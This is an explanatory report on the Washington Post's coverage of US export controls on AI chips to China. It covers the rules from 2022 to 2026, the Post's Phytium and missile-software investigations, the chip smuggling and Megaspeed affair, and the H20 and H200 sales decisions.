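# The Washington Post's reporting on AI chip export controls and US-China competition

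## What do the US chip controls restrict, and who covers them at the Post?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which are processors, mostly from Nvidia, powerful enough to train or run large AI models. The restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid or require a license for the sale of certain goods, software and know-how to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Two administrations have tightened, loosened and again tightened the rules, while chip companies lobbied against them and Chinese buyers looked for ways around them. The Washington Post has reported on the controls since shortly before the first rules came out, and on the claim that AI policy is a race with China that the United States must win.

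Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers, for weeks or months. Ordinary processors are too slow for this. An AI chip carries out thousands of multiplications at once, and developers link thousands of chips together. A developer with fewer or weaker chips can still make progress, but has to train smaller models, wait longer or find cleverer methods. A government that wants to slow a rival down can restrict chips more easily than ideas or code, which can be emailed across borders, because chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make.

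American firms hold several important positions in that small industry. Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, American companies sell most of the software engineers use to lay out circuits, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research sell machines that chip factories cannot easily do without. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, and some essential machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington could do a great deal alone but not everything. The Wire China, a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a history of the policy, traces the idea to a few analysts who saw a "chokepoint" in the supply chain around 2020 and then joined the Biden administration. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to follow only in January 2023, three months after the United States acted. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*,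 an early analysis from the think tank CSIS, described the policy as a landmark in US-China relations.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the restricted chips by performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that doubles its speed by using numbers half as long gets the same score. BIS can add other measures, such as memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets thresholds of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both.

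Any such limit gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just under it. After the first rule blocked Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips in China, the company designed modified versions for that market, the A800 and H800, and BIS banned those a year later. Officials disagreed about where to set the new technical limit. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell something close to the A800, but the other three departments involved and the White House refused.

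A seller can export a chip above the limit only with a licence from BIS, which decides on applications together with other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application. An administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market by changing the standard of review, without changing which chips need a licence. It can also close the market by leaving applications unanswered. The Wire China reported that in 2025 approvals stopped and tens of thousands of applications were left pending, while specialist staff left the Commerce Department.

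The Entity List restricts buyers rather than products. It names foreign organisations to which nobody may sell American technology without a licence, and the first Trump administration added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2019. The result disappointed the officials responsible, because suppliers argued that goods they made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. That allowed Washington to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from supplying Huawei with chips that had never entered the United States. Without this rule the later chip controls would have had little force, since Nvidia's chips are also made in Taiwan.

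The controls also apply when a Chinese company takes delivery abroad. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer's office is.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, lets the bureau issue rules without first publishing a draft and inviting comment. Reporters therefore often have no public proposal to read, and have to get advance news of a rule from officials, from companies that BIS has warned privately, or from people either of them have told.

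### The rules since October 2022

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips and computers containing them, along with limits on chipmaking equipment and on goods for Chinese supercomputers.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the first rule, closing the gap that Nvidia's A800 and H800 had used and reaching Chinese companies' facilities overseas.
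- 2025: the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from Biden's last days in office, and in August it reversed its own ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the limits for China, in exchange for a 15 percent cut.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, testing and security.
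- November 2026: BIS began to require a licence for chips bound for data centres, in any country, that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The November rule changed a basic assumption of the export controls, that they apply when something crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from serving customers who could not have been sent the chips themselves. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release of 15 November, states that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing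 controls on physical shipment. The release also states that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is odd because writing these rules is BIS's job.

The release gives no thresholds, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's reading of the full text, does. Sellers need a licence when they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. At the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, that is about 570 chips, a small installation for companies that train large models. The rule, in force since 19 November, also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying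 American buyers, and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable". The dispute affects how one reads older news reports about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because most lawyers and companies had considered the practice lawful.

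Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Huang has since returned to the job. In *No Red Flags*, a 4 December analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) nevertheless expect the tightening to continue, with more bills on the way in Congress.

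### How the Post reported the first rules

The Post reported on the October 2022 rules before they were public. On 3 October, Nakashima and Whalen (2022) wrote that the administration was preparing to use the foreign direct product rule against Chinese buyers of advanced computing chips, perhaps within the week, and that the measure would be broader than the one against Huawei. The rules BIS released on 7 October matched that description. According to a Google News listing, the New York Times also reported the plans on 3 October and the Financial Times did so the next day. Nvidia had disclosed in early September that it needed licences for its best chips, so anyone following the company could already see the outline of a larger policy.

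The Post's same-day report, *Biden administration clamps down on China’s access to chip technology*, by Nakashima, Whalen and Cadell, survives in a copy printed by the Spokesman-Review of Spokane, Washington. It described the measures as the administration's most aggressive to date against China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to the report, officials said the technology was helping China to modernise its military and even to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that the rules covered only the cases of greatest concern, to limit harm to American chip firms. This account closely matches the government's own documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also describes "targeted" updates and chips with military applications.

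The Post's next report, ten days later, gave readers some reason to doubt that the controls were "targeted". *Western Suppliers Cut Ties with Chinese Chipmakers as U.S. Curbs Bite* (Whalen, 2022) described foreign suppliers suspending business with Chinese chipmakers. Lawyers cautioned in the article that companies often stop everything after a new rule and resume some sales once they have understood it. But the article also quoted Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who thought the controls struck at China's whole effort to build a world-class chip industry, which they could do even if their purpose was military. The distinction between military purpose and economic effect has remained central to the debate, because opponents say the controls hold back an economy and supporters say the civilian and military uses of AI cannot be separated.

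### Desks, opinion pages and the cuts of 2026

Three parts of the newsroom share the subject. National security reporters have sources in the White House and the departments that decide on controls; Ellen Nakashima is the best known of them on this subject. Correspondents who cover China can report on the Chinese companies and military institutes that the controls affect. The technology desk follows Nvidia, its customers and the AI developers. Reporters from these groups often work together on important articles, and some have moved between groups. Eva Dou, for instance, covered China for the paper before moving to technology policy, and wrote a book about Huawei.

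The Post's opinion section is separate from its newsroom, which works under the executive editor, Matt Murray. The opinion section has its own editor and publishes editorials, which give the paper's institutional view, as well as columns and essays by outside contributors. Pieces with a point of view don't always look like editorials. On 4 October 2022, a day after the Nakashima and Whalen report, the Post published an essay by the historian Chris Miller on how to win the "chip war" with China, under the label "Perspective". The headline presupposed a contest that the United States ought to win. A reader who saw the two pieces side by side in a search listing, as Google News presents them, could easily attribute Miller's argument to the Post's reporters.

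The owner's influence also differs between the news and opinion sections. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Post in 2013 and announced in February 2025 that its opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets every day and leave opposing views to other publishers. *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes the announcement, which concerned opinion and contains no apparent instruction to the newsroom. Still, Amazon rents out computing power on a vast scale and has a direct interest in how Washington regulates AI chips, which is a reason to check who wrote a piece and which section it appeared in.

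On 4 February 2026 the Post laid off a third of its staff, as Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The newsroom lost more than 300 of its roughly 800 journalists. Murray's memo to the staff, reproduced in full in *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff* (Tobitt, 2026), listed national security and technology among the subjects on which the paper would now concentrate. But the 20-person team covering the technology industry lost about three-quarters of its members, including most of the San Francisco bureau and the reporter who covered Amazon, according to Tobitt, who cited the media newsletter Status. Dou also lost her job.

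The Post also laid off journalists in China, according to CJR's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026), although management had made China and national security the two priorities of the international team. That team would keep at least eight correspondents and some local staff. Murray spoke of a presence in "close to a dozen locations" with a focus on national security. Both figures date from the first days after the announcement, when staff did not know the full extent of the closures abroad.

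The damage to chip coverage is probably uneven. A reporter in Washington with good sources can still learn of a licensing decision before BIS announces it. But tracing a restricted chip to a Chinese laboratory takes people who can read Chinese procurement records, and judging what Nvidia tells its investors takes people who know the industry. The Post dismissed many of its specialists in both fields. CJR adds that the foreign bureaus had long supported the national security correspondents at home. The paper has since hired for a different desk. In October, *Washington Post adds to economics coverage* (Roush, 2026) published a staff memo naming James Politi of the Financial Times as economics editor from 30 November, overseeing coverage of economic policy at the Treasury, the White House and Congress. Because the Treasury is now writing export rules, his team may well cover some of the chip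 story.

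## What did the Post find about restricted technology reaching China?

The Post's two large investigations of restricted technology reaching China appeared in April 2021 and October 2022, before AI chip smuggling had become a big business. Both concern missile research, but they describe sales through middlemen much like those who later supplied AI chips. The reporters worked largely from Chinese records that other people could check.

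### Phytium and the hypersonic supercomputer

In *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology*, Nakashima and Shih (2021) traced a chip from design software in California to a military laboratory in southwest China. Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin, was a customer of Cadence and Synopsys, two Silicon Valley makers of such software. Alchip, a Taiwanese firm, completed Phytium's designs and dealt with TSMC, which made the chips in a factory that relies on American machinery. The chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), an institute headed by a Chinese major general. According to former US officials and Western analysts, the computer simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

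Such missiles are hard to design without a supercomputer. Engineers have to work through hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and physically testing each one would take too long and cost too much. Iain Boyd, who directs a national security centre at the University of Colorado, told the Post that the work could take a decade without supercomputers.

The evidence is stronger for some links in the chain than for others. The reporters found Phytium's founders in Chinese business registrations: a state-owned conglomerate, the city of Tianjin, and a supercomputing centre that the military's National University of Defense Technology runs. CARDC's own scientists wrote in papers from 2018 and 2019 that they had done their calculations on Phytium chips. But those papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. For the claim that the computer helped to design missiles, Nakashima and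 Shih relied on the former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous, and on the centre's record. The US government had put CARDC on the Entity List in 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation. That is good circumstantial evidence, though not proof. (The reporters also slipped on one number, giving the speed of a "petascale" computer as a trillion calculations a second. It is a thousand trillion.)

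The trade was legal at the time because the Entity List covered CARDC and the military university but not Phytium. Phytium could keep buying American software and having its chips made in Taiwan. Mark Li, an analyst at the investment firm Sanford Bernstein, told the Post that TSMC was in no position to cut off a customer the US government had not sanctioned.

TSMC replied that it knew of no TSMC product destined for military use. Alchip's chief financial officer said Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, also said that as far as the ministry knew, none of the end uses was military, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. These are mostly denials of knowledge, and TSMC's could be true even if the Post was right about where the chips ended up. Ou Si-fu, a Taiwanese defence researcher whom the Post had quoted, told the Taipei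 Times that he could not speak about Phytium specifically and that military use of Taiwanese chips would be "hard to trace".

On 8 April, a day after the article, the Commerce Department added Phytium and six other Chinese organisations to the Entity List. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) identifies the other six as four national supercomputing centres and two chip designers, and sets a presumption of denial for licence applications involving any of the seven. TSMC then stopped supplying Phytium, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*, which relied on the South China Morning Post.

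The best evidence that the article did not cause the listing is in its first version, where Nakashima and Shih reported that the Trump administration had been about to list Phytium and a handful of other companies in late 2020 but ran out of time. The package was then waiting for the Commerce Department to act. The Post rewrote the article after the listing and dropped this passage, so people who read only the later version would not know that the decision had been in preparation for months. Zafar's *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm After Report Claimed It Supplied TSMC's Chips* also mentioned that the previous administration had considered a similar step. Officials could hardly have drafted and cleared a rule on seven organisations overnight. The article may have hurried them along, or people who knew that a decision was close may have had a reason to talk to the Post that week,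 but public evidence doesn't show which.

In the rewritten version, analysts said they expected China to get around the listing unless Washington also restricted its access to foreign factories that use American tools. The Biden administration imposed that restriction for advanced chips eighteen months later.

### Missile software and its resellers

In October 2022, the month of the first chip rules, The Washington Post published a broader investigation of American technology in China's missile programmes. Its reporters collected contract solicitations and award notices from Chinese military research groups and interviewed six scientists in Chinese military laboratories and universities, who all spoke anonymously. They identified more than 300 sales of American technology since 2019 to dozens of organisations that work on hypersonics or missiles. The products came from almost 50 US firms,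 and at least 50 of the purchasers were on the Entity List.

Most of the technology the Post described was engineering software, which lets designers test an aircraft or missile on a computer before they pay for a wind tunnel. The Post also described some hardware, such as interferometers, optical instruments that take very precise measurements in wind tunnels. None of the sales it described involved AI chips. The investigation is therefore evidence of how restricted technology gets past export controls, but it doesn't show how much AI computing power China obtained.

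The Post traced one sale of software from Zona Technology, an Arizona company, to the Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics (CAAA), which two Chinese military scientists described as instrumental in a 2021 hypersonic missile test. Zona, which had received $31.6 million from a Pentagon research programme for small businesses, makes software that simulates the stresses on a vehicle in flight. Its China distributor, Jon Ding, licensed the software in 2019 to Hifar Technologies, a Beijing supplier that listed more than 50 military groups and suppliers as partners on its website. According to a contract award document, Hifar resold it to CAAA. Ding had warned Hifar not to sell to restricted groups but had not checked whether it did, "because they promised me and I trust them". Zona's chief executive said he had no knowledge of a direct sale to CAAA.

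It is less clear whether anyone broke the law. CAAA was not on the Entity List, but a separate rule requires a licence for any American product, even an ordinary one, if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to develop a missile. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, called a client list like Hifar's a "bright, bright, bright red flag". Matthew Borman, who then oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department, said companies "cannot self-blind" by selling to a distributor and asking nothing further. A prosecutor would have to show what each seller knew, and the Post did not claim to have shown that. The department would not tell the paper whether any of the companies had applied for a licence or was under investigation.

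Ansys, a large maker of engineering software, had a Chinese partner whose subsidiary won a contract in 2020 to supply Ansys software to the Beijing Institute of Technology, according to procurement documents. The United States had just put the institute on the Entity List. Ansys replied that it had no record of the sale and pointed out that software piracy is common. An award notice is good evidence that a Chinese institute agreed to buy a product, since the institute wrote the notice for its own purposes, but it is weaker evidence that the American company supplied the copy the institute received. Metacomp, another of the firms, said it did not know whether or how the military groups had obtained its software. Siemens, whose American unit's products also appeared in the documents, said it complied with export controls.

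The Post also said it could not determine whether CAAA had used the American software to design the missile tested in 2021. It could not reach CAAA, and Hifar did not answer its questions.

### How AI chips reach Chinese developers

Chinese companies get restricted AI chips mainly through diversion and remote access. In diversion, a company outside China, often a little-known one in Southeast Asia, orders servers that contain the chips, and brokers move them into China, where it is not illegal to sell them. This requires someone to deceive the seller or the authorities. With remote access, the chips stay in a data centre abroad and a Chinese company rents their computing power over the internet. This was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, as Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, and often required only a contract.

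Other outlets broke the main stories about the trade in restricted chips. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were offering them online, and it had contacted 25 of those distributors. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. The Information also published evidence of smuggling that year. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China since April. *Diversion and resale* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tries to estimate the size of this trade, draws on those four outlets and Bloomberg.

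Epoch AI does not cite the Post. Its researchers were looking for chip counts and sales volumes, so the omission is poor evidence of what the Post published, but it suggests that the Post was not leading on the subject. The layoffs of February 2026 can't explain this, because the other newspapers were already ahead in 2024. The Post's clearest contribution came earlier, when it documented how a controlled product can reach a forbidden buyer through a distributor who does not ask questions and a reseller with military clients.

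Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers measured the trade from both ends:

- On the export side, they totalled the public allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then reduced the figure for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it for smuggling that nobody has detected. The median was about 530,000.
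- On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with anything from 204 to 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

They then combined the two by simulation, with more weight on the export side. The figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

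The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of it. The total would also need revising if either the Supermicro or the Megaspeed allegation proved wrong, because together they make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged volume on the export side.

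The largest prosecution that Epoch AI found involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the company and others with smuggling AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on through brokers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025. A Bangkok firm reportedly received the servers, but Grunewald notes that running them all would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. It is therefore hard to believe that all the servers stayed there, though the charges remain allegations and not the findings of a court.

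### Megaspeed and the events at Nvidia

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, allegedly used both routes. According to *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal* (Scribner, 2026), it began as a subsidiary of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in March 2023. It became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner the same year. Its managing director, Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, resigned soon after the company changed owners that November, but employees told The Wall Street Journal that she continued to run the business.

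Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Reuters later reviewed company records of $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware deals and $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both totals could be right, since some deals may not have ended in deliveries. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. This financing matters because the rentals were legal only if Megaspeed was not really a Chinese company. Grunewald thinks Megaspeed looks almost like a Chinese company, or as if Alibaba owned the chips.

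The evidence for diversion is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. The missing 50,000 would exceed the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under licence. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later reported that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no number. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The missing chips may simply be in warehouses, and outsiders cannot tell without Nvidia's full count.

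The Information has alleged, citing two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than in all the diversion cases on Epoch AI's list combined, though some may be chips that Megaspeed bought.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Both accounts could be true, because Megaspeed reportedly had another supplier. If so, a manufacturer's refusal to sell has little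 effect unless the companies that resell its chips also refuse.

The New York Times reported on the US inquiry in October 2025, after its reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office and found two employees. The Commerce Department led the investigation at first. When Singapore authorities detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials to ask what was happening, and the Justice Department later took the case over. Stanciuc (2026) relays The New York Times's account of this in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. As with the Phytium listing, the order of events does not prove that one caused the other.

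On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US authorities suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, partly to influence Jensen Huang's views on selling AI chips to Chinese firms. China denied it. Jensen Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual" and said the company had counted every chip, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). In early November he admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia announced on 12 November that he had resigned, and on 23 November that its board had unanimously reinstated him. After hearing from senior US officials, the board was confident that his return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the board's chair had said only days before that it did not intend to bring him back. The board's own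 investigation continues.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six apparent affiliates on the Entity List on the day he returned. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but "commerce has the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the centre of the Nvidia scandal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House about the delay, but the Commerce Department denies that he did.

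Grunewald and Scribner credit the main disclosures about Megaspeed to other outlets, chiefly The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Information. Such accounts credit whoever published first, so readers can't tell from them how much the Post wrote about the affair.

House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China, but he told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers. He also said the companies that rent computing power from Nvidia's buyers are "not my customers", which makes it hard for Nvidia to know them. The American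 software firms had given the Post a similar answer in 2022.

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony, also limits its denial to what he and Nvidia believed. Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. He also described new compliance posts and a system called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate chips, although he told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee wants to hear from Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.

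## How has the Post covered the dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China?

Chinese companies smuggle and rent Nvidia chips because China makes too few good chips itself. How long this shortage will last matters a great deal in the argument over selling to them openly. The Post reported on China's progress in making chips on 2 September 2023, after Huawei launched a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro.

### Huawei's phone and the 7-nanometre chip

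The phone ran on a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations, which fit more circuitry into the same space. Apple and Huawei had both sold phones with 7-nanometre chips from TSMC in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind, but the US government had tried to stop it from getting even that far.

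According to The Asia Business Daily's *US 'Shocked' by Huawei's New Product*, the Post reported that Huawei's new phone had made US officials worry that sanctions had failed to stop China's progress in key technologies. Public evidence about the phone's processor was still thin. Huawei had not disclosed which one it used, though Chinese state television had named SMIC as the maker and some buyers had run speed tests. Huawei launched the phone while Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was visiting China. A month later, according to Lim (2023) in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*, she told a Senate hearing that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the controls.

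The phone probably depended on American technology, though Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge thought it showed that a company could design and make a capable product without it. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* points out that every 7-nanometre factory in the world relies on American technology, and that Chinese toolmakers could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment such a factory needs. Industry officials told the think tank that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software.

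The chip did show that the October 2022 rules had not met one of their aims, which was to push Chinese chipmaking back to before the 14-nanometre generation. SMIC had improved instead. But it was already selling simpler 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, before those rules existed. Under a December 2020 restriction, officials were to refuse SMIC only equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Hardly any equipment fits that description, because factories can use most of the same machines for older chips. CSIS cites a Reuters analysis that found the Commerce Department approved nearly $42 billion worth of licences for SMIC's suppliers in about six months.

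The controls had still badly damaged Huawei. In early 2023 the company hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. One good phone is also weak evidence about AI, because it doesn't show how many of the much bigger AI chips SMIC could make. In December 2024 Savov and Wu (2024) reported, in *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*, that Huawei had made less progress than expected. Earlier reports had suggested it would make 5-nanometre chips that year. The officials' worry in the Post's article was reasonable, but the controls were still slowing China down.

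### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China, which cost the company about $2.5 billion in revenue that quarter. In July the White House let companies apply for licences again, after a trade agreement in which China eased its restrictions on rare earth minerals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* (2025) attributes the change partly to a fight among Trump's allies, some of whom wanted to cut China off completely.

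On 10 August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day, as Ruwitch (2025) reported for NPR in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and Jensen Huang had talked him down. Nvidia could have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April, and the government's share would have been $1.1 billion.

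Nobody had put the terms of the deal in writing, according to Gulf Today's *Trump's deal puts our national security on sale* (2025), and the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out whether it was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the two companies that would have paid had agreed to it, so it was unclear who could sue.

Other outlets picked up two of the Post's interviews, though the paper did not break the story. Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush, told the Post that the arrangement "seems like bribery or blackmail, or both". William Aceves, a law professor, said that companies, universities and law firms had repeatedly chosen to pay rather than fight the administration in court, even when its case had little merit. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reprinted his comment. Neither interview revealed anything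 new about the terms. Padilla's is more useful because he had administered export controls and was saying that they are not supposed to raise money at all.

Soon after the H20 deal, China's internet regulator barred Chinese firms from buying the chip, citing security concerns, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China if the government received 25 percent. Albergotti (2025) first reported the story for Semafor in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. The Post's technology desk published its own report the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) gave the most informative account of the reasoning. A person familiar with the deliberations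 said officials had considered everything from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market with American chips. Trump chose the H200 after concluding it carried a lower security risk, because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. An exporter must certify that American buyers have enough chips, and can ship to China no more than half the volume it sells to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must show that its security procedures are adequate and that it will not use the chips for military purposes. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. The administration presumably chose this route because the Constitution does not forbid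 taxes on imports.

Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

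Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, while the hardware Megaspeed imported cost around $34,000 per chip. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia between Huang's resignation and his return, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. So eleven months after Trump's announcement, few of the chips had reached the mainland.

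### Would sales hold Huawei back?

Supporters of the sales make a commercial case for them. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that American chips would keep Chinese customers "addicted" and leave less business for Huawei. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that the revenue pays for Nvidia's research into its next chips. ITIF opposed the 25 percent fee because it reduces that funding.

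This argument assumes that Huawei would otherwise make the sales that Nvidia loses. *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, a December 2025 opinion article in The New York Times, estimated that China would produce 1 to 3 percent as much total computing power as American companies. If that is roughly right, Huawei can sell every chip that Chinese factories can make whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and a ban mostly leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips. The estimate comes from opponents of the sales, but it is compatible with the administration's view of Huawei, because Huawei may have a system that performs as well as Nvidia's and still be unable to build many of them.

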